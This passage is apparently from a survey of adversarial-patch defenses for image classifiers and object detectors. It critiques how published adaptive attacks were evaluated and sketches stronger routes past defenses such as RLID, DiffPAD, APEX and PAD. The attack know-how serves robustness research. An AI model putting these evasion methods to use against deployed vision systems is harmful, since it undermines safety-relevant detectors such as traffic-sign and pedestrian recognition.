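A blank square hides part of the scene and can cause errors, as SAC's black squares sometimes did. To avoid this, several defenses fill the masked region with new content generated from the rest of the image. The fill depends on the pixels the mask leaves exposed, so an attacker who keeps a few patch pixels exposed can influence it too. A learned fill also adds a large network, and sometimes random numbers, to the computation that gradients must pass through.

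### A layer designed to block gradients

*CIIDefence* (ICCV 2019) used inpainting against perturbations spread over the whole image. It inpainted only the regions that most influenced the classifier's answer. Its designers argued that the perturbation is also most prominent there, and that filling a few regions is much easier than reconstructing a whole image. They combined this with wavelet denoising, which splits an image into components at several scales and shrinks the weak ones. They intended the combination to be non-differentiable, so that an attacker could not backpropagate through it.

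The designers also attacked the layer with BPDA. The defense withstood the attack, and they concluded that no simple differentiable function approximates the layer well. But their evidence covers only the approximations they tried, and Athalye and colleagues had shown a year earlier that a defense can defeat gradient attacks without being robust.

Most of such a layer is differentiable anyway. A wavelet transform is linear. The usual shrinking rule subtracts a fixed amount from each component and sets the weakest to zero, so with an amount of 0.10, a component of 0.30 becomes 0.20 (slope 1) and a component of 0.05 becomes 0 (slope 0). If the inpainter is a neural network, it is differentiable too. Only the choice of regions behaves like a hard mask, staying the same under most small changes to the image. An attacker can hold the regions fixed and backpropagate through everything else to get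 the exact local gradient. This gradient would miss the jumps that occur when the choice of regions changes, but it would be a much better guide than approximating the layer's gradient with the identity.

### How exposed pixels steer the fill

For a patch removal pipeline, the fill term of the gradient at input pixel k is Σᵢ gᵢMᵢ ∂cᵢ/∂xₖ, which is zero for a constant fill. Suppose instead that an inpainting network G generates the fill from the exposed pixels and the mask, so that c = G((1 − M)x, M). The chain rule then splits the fill term into two sums:

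Σᵢ gᵢMᵢ ∂Gᵢ/∂xₖ + Σᵢ gᵢMᵢ Σⱼ (∂Gᵢ/∂Mⱼ)(∂Mⱼ/∂xₖ)

The left-hand sum holds the mask fixed and describes how pixel k affects the generated content. G is differentiable, so this sum needs no surrogate gradient. It is zero for any pixel under the mask because G never receives that pixel. The right-hand sum describes how pixel k changes the fill by changing the mask's shape. It contains the derivative of the hard mask, so it needs a surrogate gradient such as the STE.

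Suppose the patch detector finds the 42 × 42 toaster sticker but misses a border two pixels wide. The border has 42² − 38² = 320 pixels and the hole has 1,444. If the hole is filled with black, the attacker controls only the border. With a learned fill, the border also influences what the inpainter puts in the hole. Since every pixel next to the hole belongs to the patch, an inpainter that works mainly from nearby pixels would take its colours and textures from the patch. Enlarging the mask by two pixels prevents this, because the inpainter then receives no patch pixels.

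*Markpainting* (2021) shows that altered images can make inpainting networks generate content of the attacker's choice, even when its colours and structures appear in neither the image nor the training data. One version works whatever mask the user draws. A patch attacker controls much less of the input, because only the part of the patch left unmasked can steer the inpainting.

A two-pixel patch shows what each backward pass captures. The mask is fixed and covers pixel v but not pixel u, and the inpainter fills v with a copy of u. Suppose the downstream loss is 2v′ − u′, where u′ and v′ are the pixel values after inpainting. Both equal u, so the real loss is 2u − u = u, and the attacker should raise u.

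| Backward pass | Gradient for u | Gradient for v | Loss, starting from u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for the whole pipeline | −1 | +2 | falls to 0 |
| Fill treated as a constant | −1 | 0 | falls to 0 |
| Exact gradient of the inpainter | −1 + 2 = +1 | 0 | rises to 1 |

The fill came from u, but the identity approximation sends the gradient at the filled pixel back to v, where it has no effect. Running the inpainter with gradients switched off saves memory but gives u the same wrong direction. Only the exact gradient includes u's effect on the fill.

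EOT only averages over random noise in the fill. If the inpainter added noise to its copy of u, averaging the identity's gradient would still give −1, no matter how many samples the attacker drew.

The exact inpainter gradient is also zero if the mask covers the whole patch, as it is with a black fill. The attacker then has to lower the patch detector's scores, either with a separate penalty or with an STE at the threshold. In the earlier pseudocode, the STE version needs only one new line:

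```
x_clean = (1 - M) * x + M * inpaint((1 - M) * x, M)
```

The forward pass uses the hard mask as M, so the inpainter receives the binary mask it was designed to take, and the backward pass includes both sums.

### Locating and inpainting patches on traffic signs

Chen and Wei tested DW and LGS on traffic signs to compare them with their own defense, RLID, which trains a locating network and an inpainting network together. The locating network has one branch for finding the edges of a patch and another for finding regions where the deeper layers of a network respond abnormally strongly. The locating network's last layer is a sigmoid, and Chen and Wei describe no threshold after it.

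Their inpainter starts from the internal features of the attacked image and adjusts the masked area to match its surroundings:

T = σ(xₙ) · (xₘ − μ(xₘ)) / σ(xₘ) + μ(xₙ)

where xₙ is a ring around the mask, xₘ is the masked area together with that ring, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. This gives the patch the brightness and contrast of the area around it but keeps its pattern. Suppose the patch alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, and the ring has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. If the ring is thin enough to ignore in xₘ, the patch has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4, and the result alternates between 0.5 and 0.7. The pattern survives at a quarter of its contrast.

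Later layers may well remove the rest of the pattern, since Chen and Wei trained them to reproduce the original image and the features that a VGG19 network extracts from it. But the fill in RLID depends on the masked pixels, so gradients can reach every patch pixel even when the mask is perfect. As described, the whole pipeline consists of differentiable layers, so an attacker could start with plain backpropagation, without a differentiable approximation of any step.

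Chen and Wei instead combined BPDA with Brown and colleagues' sticker attack and with LaVAN. They don't state which stand-in they used for RLID. The table gives the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on 800 images with patches covering 5% of the image area. In the sticker and LaVAN rows without BPDA, the patches were made separately for each image.

| Attack | No defense | RLID |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 97.37% | 95.50% |
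| Sticker attack | 2.38% | 91.25% |
| Sticker attack with BPDA | 4.38% | 89.38% |
| LaVAN | 2.63% | 89.13% |
| LaVAN with BPDA | 8.75% | 88.00% |
| Realistic stickers | 29.50% | 83.88% |

Chen and Wei say BPDA lowered RLID's score by about three points, but they measure that drop from the 92.88% RLID scored against patches shared across all images. Measured from its scores against per-image patches, the drop is 1.9 points (15 images) for the sticker attack and 1.1 points (9 images) for LaVAN.

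The BPDA runs also seem to have used a weaker attack. An undefended classifier has no defense to approximate, so its accuracy should be the same with and without BPDA. Under LaVAN, it was 6 points (49 images) higher with BPDA, far more than the 9 images BPDA gained against RLID. Fewer optimization steps or different random patch locations could explain this. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of knowing the defense with the effect of a weaker attack.

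The last row of the table is the clearest sign that the adaptive attack missed something. The realistic-sticker attack only searches for the best place to put ordinary stickers. It isn't adapted to the defense and doesn't need the classifier's gradients, yet it reduced RLID's accuracy to 83.88%, about 4 points below the strongest BPDA result. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign.

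The BPDA attack also left out several things that an informed attacker would try. Chen and Wei describe no loss term for lowering the locating network's scores. They report that RLID's protection drops sharply if a patch has an unfamiliar shape or smoother edges than the patches in training. A differentiable penalty on sharp edges would steer the search towards patches with smoother edges. Finally, the attack aimed for one target class, which is harder than causing any error.

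Chen and Wei also didn't run the blank-square check. When they replaced the inpainter with a black fill, accuracy under shared sticker patches fell from 92.88% to 73.88%. The locating network came from the same training procedure, so most of the 19-point drop probably comes from the black squares, which hide much of a small traffic sign. If the locating network failed to mask an attacker's black square, the classifier would receive much the same image as in the black-fill version, and accuracy could fall well below the 88% measured under BPDA, though the edge branch may detect the square.

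On traffic sign detection, RLID raised mAP under attack from about 0.2 to between 0.44 and 0.51, compared with 0.89 on clean images. Chen and Wei did not test an adaptive attack on this task.

### Filling blocks with a GAN

Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, find patches by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. They divide each colour channel of a 224 × 224 image into 64 blocks of 28 × 28 pixels and compute the total variation of each block. A block counts as an outlier if its value exceeds

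O = Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the blocks fall below. They set outlier blocks to zero and fill them with a generator trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

The pipeline is deterministic, and only the comparison with O lacks a useful derivative. Sharma and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. Their main test used ready-made patches from the ImageNet-Patch benchmark, and they also trained single and multiple patches on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In both tests, "white-box" means access to the classifier, not to the defense. On ImageNet-Patch, the defense raised average accuracy across six classifiers from 42.4% to 60.1% under attack and lowered it from 69.9% to 66.7% on clean images.

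Sharma and colleagues also measured how much the generator improves accuracy over masking alone. Top-3 accuracy, averaged over ten patches and the unattacked images, was 54% without a defense, 70% with masking alone and 79% with masking and inpainting.

They found little difference between white-box and black-box patches, and explain that total variation does not depend on how the attacker made the patch. This explanation holds only for attackers who ignore the defense. Total variation has a simple gradient, so an attacker can add a penalty for each block whose total variation exceeds O and optimize a smooth patch. This is the same joint loss, with a formula in place of a trained patch detector.

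The outlier rule is also weak against several patches at once, and exploiting this takes no gradient. A patch covering 5% of the image is about 50 × 50 pixels and touches 4 to 9 blocks. Four such patches touch 16 to 36 of the 64 blocks if they don't overlap, which is a quarter to about half of the image. Q₃ is then likely to be the value of a patch block, and since O lies above Q₃, many patch blocks are no longer outliers. With ResNet-18, the defended classifier was right on 76 of 100 clean images, 72 with one patch, 52 with two, 42 with three and 23 with four. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to how much of the scene the patches hide. That certainly contributes, but the rule may also have stopped detecting the patches.

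### What diffusion sampling does to the gradient

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model both to find the patch and to inpaint the masked region. It shrinks the image, restores its resolution with the diffusion model and compares the result with the input, because the patch tends to change more than the rest. It marks the pixels that changed by more than a threshold and estimates the patch's area from their number. It then slides a square window of that area over the image and chooses the position that contains the most marked pixels. The threshold, the count and the choice of window position have no useful derivatives, and the restoration and inpainting are both random.

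At each denoising step, the diffusion network estimates the finished image x̂ from a noisy version of it. To inpaint, DiffPAD mixes each estimate with the exposed pixels. In the notation used so far, the mixture is

x̃ = ((1 − M)x + ηx̂) / ((1 − M) + η)

where η is a weight that varies over the steps. At a masked pixel, x̃ equals x̂ and the input pixel has no effect. At an exposed pixel, the mixture changes with the input at a rate of 1/(1 + η). The sampler therefore puts the exposed pixels back at every step, and the network spreads their influence into the hole on the next one.

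Computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through every call to the diffusion network. The sampling noise also changes the gradient from run to run, so an attacker needs EOT to average over it. An attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step would run DiffPAD 1,000 times per image, and each run generates two images by diffusion. Even so, the exposed pixels influence the inpainted content.

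Fu and colleagues used an attack that needed much less computation. They applied BPDA on the assumption that the defense's output equals the clean input. Taken literally, this would give no gradient, because the clean image doesn't depend on the patch, so they presumably treated the defense as the identity function in the backward pass. The attack ran for 100 iterations, while their non-adaptive attacks with the same two methods ran for 500. Their reported settings include no averaging over random draws. The table shows the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier. Fu and colleagues copied every row except their own from an earlier paper on DIFFender, another diffusion-based defense.

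| Defense | No patch | Sticker attack with BPDA | LaVAN with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| JPEG compression | 48.8% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |
| DiffPAD | 94.1% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The identity approximates JPEG compression well, but for SAC, DIFFender and DiffPAD it is wrong in the patch region. Fu and colleagues themselves attribute JPEG compression's low score to the gradients of subtle, whole-image changes being easier to approximate than those of drastic local ones. If so, the scores partly measure how well the identity fits each defense, and a high score for DiffPAD is weak evidence that working patches are rare.

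They also say the extra randomness from more diffusion steps helps against adaptive attacks. This is close to the reasoning behind CIIDefence six years earlier, which relied on a missing derivative instead of noise. The newer argument has the same flaw, since an attacker with enough computing power can average out the noise.

The non-adaptive results suggest that DiffPAD finds ordinary patches well. With the classifier Swin-V2, accuracy was 82.1% under the sticker attack and 81.7% on clean images. The diffusion fill adds little accuracy. Leaving the masked region blank lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.1 points under the two attacks with another classifier, ConvNeXt. With Swin-V2, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points under one attack and raised it by 0.7 points under the other.

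DiffPAD's masks are good enough to stop ordinary patches but can leave pixels that an attacker could exploit. For 5% patches, the estimated and true patch regions had an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 85%. If the window is the right size but shifted to one side, an IoU of 85% leaves a strip of about 8% of the patch exposed next to the inpainted region. An attacker with the inpainter's gradient could optimize that strip to affect both the classifier and the inpainted content. A window that is slightly too large may instead cover the whole patch.

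### APEX and three added loss terms

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), built APEX, which protects object detectors without training on patches. It works in these steps:

1. Run the object detector with a confidence cutoff of 0.1, far below the usual 0.5, and crop the image around each box it finds.
2. In each crop, compute a map of how poorly each block's grey levels predict those of its neighbours (low mutual information), and another map of abrupt edges.
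3. Add the two maps and mark the highest 15% of pixels.
4. Divide the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and keep the segments that are at least 70% marked.
5. Enlarge the resulting mask slightly and fill it with LaMa, a ready-made inpainting network.

The segmentation network and LaMa have useful derivatives, but box selection, grey-level counting, the percentile cutoff and the test on each segment do not. None of the steps is random by design.

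For the adaptive attack, Wang and colleagues added terms to the loss of AdvPatch, an existing attack that hides people from object detectors. They don't describe passing gradients through the segmentation network or LaMa. One added term is the average number of boxes above a confidence cutoff. The gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so this term can't guide the patch's optimization unless the code replaced it with a smooth version. Another term matches the mean and standard deviation of the blurred patch to those of the surrounding area. But APEX looks for low mutual information, and random noise can match both statistics without helping to predict neighbouring pixels. A third version of the attack combines both terms. Wang and colleagues also mention a term against the edge map, but their loss formulas don't include one.

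They optimized these patches for up to 500 epochs against YOLOv2, an object detector not among the five in their main tests. The adaptive patches lit up less of the map, but APEX still located them and restored average precision to slightly below its level under the ordinary attack. They call this partial robustness and argue that a loss term can weaken a patch's statistical traces but can't remove them entirely. If the box-counting term had no gradient, though, only one of the three attacks' two ingredients affected the optimization, and it targeted the wrong statistic.

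LAP patches, which are flower-shaped and made without any knowledge of APEX, do more damage than AdvPatch. With the object detector YOLOv3, APEX scored 90.23% mAP under AdvPatch and 76.84% under LAP. It located 82.42% of the AdvPatch patches and 62.33% of the LAP ones. An adaptive attacker would therefore do better to start from LAP than from AdvPatch.

The low-confidence boxes may offer a more direct way past APEX. It examines only the crops around boxes with a confidence above 0.1, so a patch that pushes a person's confidence below 0.1 both hides the person and, unless another box covers the patch, keeps APEX from examining it. Hiding the person and evading the defense can conflict in attacks on SAC and PatchZero, but they don't here. Wang and colleagues argue that existing attacks can't push confidence that low, but those attacks only had to get below the usual cutoff. An attacker could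 penalize any confidence above 0.1 and compute the gradient through the object detector alone. The full pipeline, which takes 7 to 9 seconds per image, would be needed only to check the finished patch.

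## Re-tests of many defenses by other groups

Most of the scores so far come from the defenses' own designers, who also chose the attack, the patch size and the downstream model. Zheng and colleagues instead tested 11 defenses under the same conditions. Other groups have re-tested Segment and Complete (SAC), LGS and several other defenses on faces and clothing.

### One benchmark for eleven defenses

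Zheng and colleagues' benchmark tests pedestrian detection with 13 patch attacks and 11 object detectors. They ran eight of the attacks against every detector and the other five against one or two each, which gave 94 patches, and pasted each patch into 1,000 images. Most of the patches hide people from the detector, and a few make it report people who aren't there. They measured the average precision (AP) for people, the attack success rate, the time per image, and how well the mask overlaps the patch.

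Each patch is universal, meaning the attack optimizes a single patch over many images. The loss also rewards smoothness. Zheng and colleagues call the setting white-box, but the attacker has access only to the object detector, so the main comparison is non-adaptive. The table gives AP for people, in percent. "Lowest" is the worst result over all combinations of detector and hiding attack in that comparison.

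| Defense | No patch | Average under attack | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not reported |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

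The table tests a modified version of LGS. Zheng and colleagues judged that dimming noisy pixels would not remove patches optimized for smoothness, so they kept LGS's method of finding the patch but filled the region as the other defenses do. This change also removes the smooth formula that Chiang and colleagues had backpropagated through. Zheng and colleagues used the same fill for Adyolo, which adds a "patch" class to an object detector. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so its row is based on a reconstruction.

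With its published weights, SAC lost about 32 points in the benchmark to patches that weren't optimized to evade it. In Liu and colleagues' own COCO test, such patches had lowered its mAP by 4 points at the size its U-Net was trained on. The loss was probably larger in the benchmark because the U-Net was trained on square, noisy patches, and the benchmark's are smoother and more varied. Against GNAP, an attack that produces natural-looking dog pictures, SAC's masks overlapped the patches by 0.07%, and AP was 73.47%, compared with 73.48% without a defense. After Zheng and colleagues retrained the U-Net on their own dataset, AP against a rectangular patch from outside that training set rose from 4.17% to 71.29%.

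The two remaining defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified. With one patch and YOLOv3 as the detector, they scored 68.50% and 69.16%, while NutNet scored 87.42%. Zheng and colleagues count this in favor of the uncertified defenses. But the attack was not adapted to any of the tested defenses, and NutNet has no guaranteed limit on how far an adaptive attacker could lower its score.

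### Mask overlap is a poor guide

NAPGuard produced the most accurate masks, but NutNet protected the detectors best. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare defenses by the AP of the attacked object. This AP agrees with defense performance partly because they measured performance by attack success rate, which comes from the same detector outputs. The more useful finding is that mask accuracy predicts neither AP nor attack success rate.

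The benchmark measures mask accuracy by intersection over union (IoU). A mask that covers the whole patch plus three times as much background has an IoU of 25%. A mask that covers a quarter of the patch and no background has the same IoU but leaves most of the patch in place.

PAD and SAC come close to these two cases. PAD looks for regions that differ from their surroundings and outlines them with the Segment Anything Model (SAM). It tends to mask background as well, while SAC draws small masks. Against the T-SEA attack, mask overlap was similar, at 23.9% for PAD and 21.2% for SAC, but AP was 73.6% with PAD and 48.8% with SAC.

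As patches got larger, the defenses found them more easily but protected the object detectors less well. A paper that reports only patch-detection accuracy could therefore make its defense appear to improve as the attack gets stronger.

Defenses can also fail by masking too much. On 540 photographed frames with printed patches, several defenses overtook PAD because PAD often misidentified people as patches and erased them. An attacker who wants to hide a person could try to provoke this error.

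### Black, grey or inpainted fills

Zheng and colleagues also compared ways to fill the masked region. Black did better than grey, while inpainting's results varied by defense. The differences were small, and the quality of the defense mattered much more. They argue that slow, faithful restoration is unnecessary because the fill only has to remove the patch.

Chen and Wei's traffic-sign test had the opposite result, with a black fill lowering performance by 19 points. This is probably because a black square can hide much of a small sign, while a patch on a pedestrian usually leaves the head and legs visible.

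As far as Zheng and colleagues describe it, the fill test did not include an attacker who uses patch pixels the mask missed to steer the inpainter. Such an attacker could only make inpainting look worse. If inpainting adds little accuracy for pedestrians, filling with a constant colour is safer, because exposed patch pixels can't influence the fill.

### The adaptive protocol

For the adaptive test, Zheng and colleagues repeated the attacks published with five of the defenses and wrote new ones for the other four, whose papers had none.

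| Defense | Adaptive attack | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Designers' attack, with straight-through estimators | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Designers' attack | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Designers' attack, with BPDA and EOT | Less affected than NutNet |
| Zmask, Jedi | Designers' attacks | Attacks ineffective |
| Adyolo, NAPGuard | New: the defense's output added to the loss | Affected |
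| LGS | New: patch smoothness added to the loss | Bypassed more easily than Zmask and Jedi |
| PAD | New: patch kept consistent with its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

The attack on Adyolo and NAPGuard has the same form as the joint attack that broke SAC and PatchZero and needs no substitute gradient. *DIFFender* (2023) describes an attack on its own defense that uses straight-through estimators at the thresholds and averages over the diffusion model's noise.

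Zheng and colleagues don't report the number of steps, the step size, the number of random draws or the weight of the added loss terms. They show the scores before and after only in a chart, without numerical values, so a reader can't tell whether an attack had levelled off, or whether the attack on PAD had as much computing time as the one on SAC.

The SAC result is still informative because both the attack and the weights came from SAC's designers, who had measured a loss of at most 2.1 points of mAP. The straight-through gradient was presumably as crude in both tests, so the difference probably comes from the patches, and perhaps from the effort put into the attack. SAC's U-Net is already unreliable on smooth universal patches, so an attack that uses one relies less on the gradient.

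### Complex and random defenses

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses with complex or stochastic models are relatively robust, and they give PAD as an example of a complex one. They attribute its robustness to the large SAM network, which they say makes gradients hard to optimize. But their attack sent no gradient through SAM because they considered its gradients untraceable. It instead used loss terms that make the patch resemble its surroundings, so the experiment can't show that optimizing through SAM fails.

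As with APEX, the segmentation network has useful derivatives, and only the steps around it need differentiable approximations. The substitute loss may also have been too strict. A patch only has to stay below PAD's thresholds, and forcing it to match the scene more closely could remove the features that fool the object detector.

PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, so training a universal patch for 100 passes over 1,000 images would take about 35 days for the forward passes alone. An attacker might need far fewer images, but few evaluators would try. This test doesn't show whether PAD is strong or just slow to attack.

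Zheng and colleagues say that the diffusion model's randomness makes it harder to train an attack on DIFFender. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) also attributes DIFFender's resistance to this randomness. But noise should matter less for a universal patch than for one made for a single image, because each training image brings fresh noise and the optimizer averages over it even without EOT. If the attack stopped improving anyway, it may have been too short, or its gradient may have been biased at the thresholds or inside the diffusion model. Longer runs and more draws would fix an attack that was too short, but not a biased gradient.

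An evaluator can test whether noise or a poor gradient is blocking an attack on DIFFender by freezing its random numbers, which makes the pipeline deterministic. If the attack then succeeds, noise was the obstacle, and EOT with enough draws should overcome it. If the attack still fails, more draws are unlikely to help, and the evaluator should look for a better gradient.

EOT would be slow but feasible. *TARO* (2026), which tests a diffusion defense against small changes to the whole image, reports a budget of 50 iterations with 15 draws each, or 750 runs. DIFFender takes about 12 seconds per image in the benchmark, so 750 runs would take about two and a half hours per image, not counting the backward passes.

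Similar memory and compute demands leave gaps in other evaluations too. *DRIFT* (2025) lists the diffusion defense DiffPure as "NA" because full gradients needed more memory than was available. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one defense out of its adaptive test because each run needed three diffusion passes. Reporting "NA" is less misleading than reporting a high score from an attack run with too little compute. Random defenses that take little compute to sample have fared badly. In the DRIFT tests, BaRT, which applies random transformations to the image, kept at most about 11% accuracy under attacks with BPDA and EOT.

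Zmask, Jedi and DIFFender held up in the adaptive test, but they are also the three weakest defenses against ordinary patches. An adaptive attack may add little when ready-made patches already get past a defense. Zmask's lowest score, 6.43%, came without any adaptation, on a detector that averaged 4.56% with no defense.

### Face recognition and irregular patches

*RADAP* re-tested SAC with a sigmoid at the threshold, which Xu and colleagues had believed was stronger than SAC's own straight-through estimator. The test used a face classifier for 100 people and images of 112 × 112 pixels. The attack ran PGD for 100 steps of 0.007, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. It confined the patch to one of five shapes: eyeglass frames, a sticker, a respirator mask, random rectangles, or irregular blobs made by thresholding smooth random noise.

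RADAP's own defense also uses a U-Net. A second step divides the mask into an 8 × 8 grid of cells, each 14 × 14 pixels, and fills any cell that has more than 14 marked pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defense and attack | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator | Rectangles | Blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, attack ignores it | 30.76 | 90.66 | 79.24 | 88.98 | 21.83 |
| SAC, sigmoid attack | 14.42 | 88.88 | 69.83 | 85.37 | 26.29 |
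| RADAP without cells, attack ignores it | 91.39 | 92.55 | 87.46 | 92.11 | 78.86 |
| RADAP without cells, sigmoid attack | 16.45 | 71.90 | 4.61 | 61.38 | 26.40 |
| RADAP with cells, attack ignores it | 84.72 | 91.28 | 83.55 | 89.97 | 69.79 |
| RADAP with cells, sigmoid attack | 82.85 | 91.15 | 81.81 | 89.76 | 69.75 |

SAC failed on glasses and blob patches even when the attack was not adapted to it. With a perfect mask, the same face classifier reached 88.70% accuracy on glasses and 71.93% on blobs, which is 58 and 50 points higher than with SAC's masks. *RADAP* attributes the failure to complex patch shapes and to patches made of several separate pieces, which it calls "holes".

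This can happen because of SAC's shape completion, which accepts a candidate square only if it contains more than half of the marked pixels. If a patch consists of three equal pieces, and no square of a listed size holds more than one of them, every candidate fails. SAC then treats the image as having no patch, even if the U-Net marked all three pieces perfectly. Liu and colleagues avoided this for round and rectangular patches by adding the raw mask to the completed one, but it isn't clear that the re-test did the same.

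SAC's results on face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, look like this kind of total failure. With a patch made of blobs and a threshold that lets through one impostor in a thousand, SAC accepted between 0% and 0.2% of genuine pairs across five face models, while LGS accepted between 79.5% and 97.0%. Neither defense faced an adaptive attack in these tests.

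On stickers and rectangles, which suit SAC better, the sigmoid attack lowered SAC's accuracy by only 1.8 and 3.6 points. The sigmoid alone didn't break SAC, although the limit of 0.3 restricted the attack and *RADAP* has no straight-through attack for comparison. On blobs, the sigmoid attack lowered accuracy less than the attack that ignored SAC, which is a sign of a weak attack, so SAC's accuracy there is at most 21.83%.

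The sigmoid worked much better against RADAP's U-Net without the cells, where respirator patches cut accuracy from 87.46% to 4.61%. *RADAP* describes this version as suffering from obfuscated gradients, which the cells then mitigate. The evidence suggests the opposite, because the attack had a useful gradient until the designers added the cells, which apply another counting threshold. With the cells, the attack gained only 0.04 to 1.87 points.

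The cells may give some protection, since an attacker has to hide about 93% of the marked pixels in a cell to uncover it. But *RADAP* describes a sigmoid only for the U-Net's threshold and doesn't explain how a gradient passes through the cell count. The joint attack would not need that gradient, because an empty mask leaves every cell empty. The U-Net had no adversarial training of the kind SAC's had, so it may be easy to make it output an empty mask.

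### Patches that ignore the defense

Zheng and colleagues argue that Zmask and Jedi survive because a working patch needs strong activations or high entropy. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such properties hold for larger patches. It begins with FNC, which clips unusually large feature values inside the network and so relies on much the same property as Zmask. At the usual patch size, FNC kept AP above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. When patches were 1.5 times as wide, an adaptive attack removed this advantage, though AP stayed above 60% under the non-adaptive attack. The number of adjustable pixel values was the same at every size, so the extra area caused the loss.

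They then optimized textures for a whole shirt and trousers and printed them. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN. The AP columns are from rendered images, and the attack success rates are from photographs of people wearing the clothes. They optimized the combined texture against the undefended detector, an adversarially trained one and FNC, but not against any of the removal defenses listed here.

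| Defense | AP, random texture | AP, texture made on undefended detector | Success rate, same texture printed | Success rate, combined texture printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52% | 0.03% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| SAC | 48.46% | 0.43% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 87.35% | 0.08% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| LGS | 89.21% | 0.87% | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 88.65% | 5.32% | 78.91% | 87.50% |

No attack in this table used a gradient through SAC, NAPGuard, LGS or Jedi, so the results don't depend on the quality of a BPDA substitute. With SAC or NAPGuard, the attack success rate was exactly the same as with no defense on all four textures that Zhang and colleagues printed, including the two in this table. Neither defense probably masked anything that affected the result. In the rendered images, SAC also masked too much, since random clothing alone cut its AP by 40 points.

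Jedi's failure weakens the claim that entropy reveals an attack, at least when the attacker controls a large area, but doesn't refute it for small patches. Jedi may also have detected the clothing and erased the wearer along with it, which would hide the person just as well.

Small patches can also get past defenses they weren't adapted to. *IAP* (2025) optimizes patches to be nearly invisible and chooses where to put them. Although it made them against the classifier alone, it reports high success rates against Jedi, Jujutsu, SAC, DW, DIFFender and DiffPAD. Brown and colleagues' sticker attack succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time against the same six defenses. The DiffPAD paper had reported at least 88% accuracy under BPDA, but both attacks it used produced conspicuous patches, which DiffPAD finds most easily because it searches for large changes.
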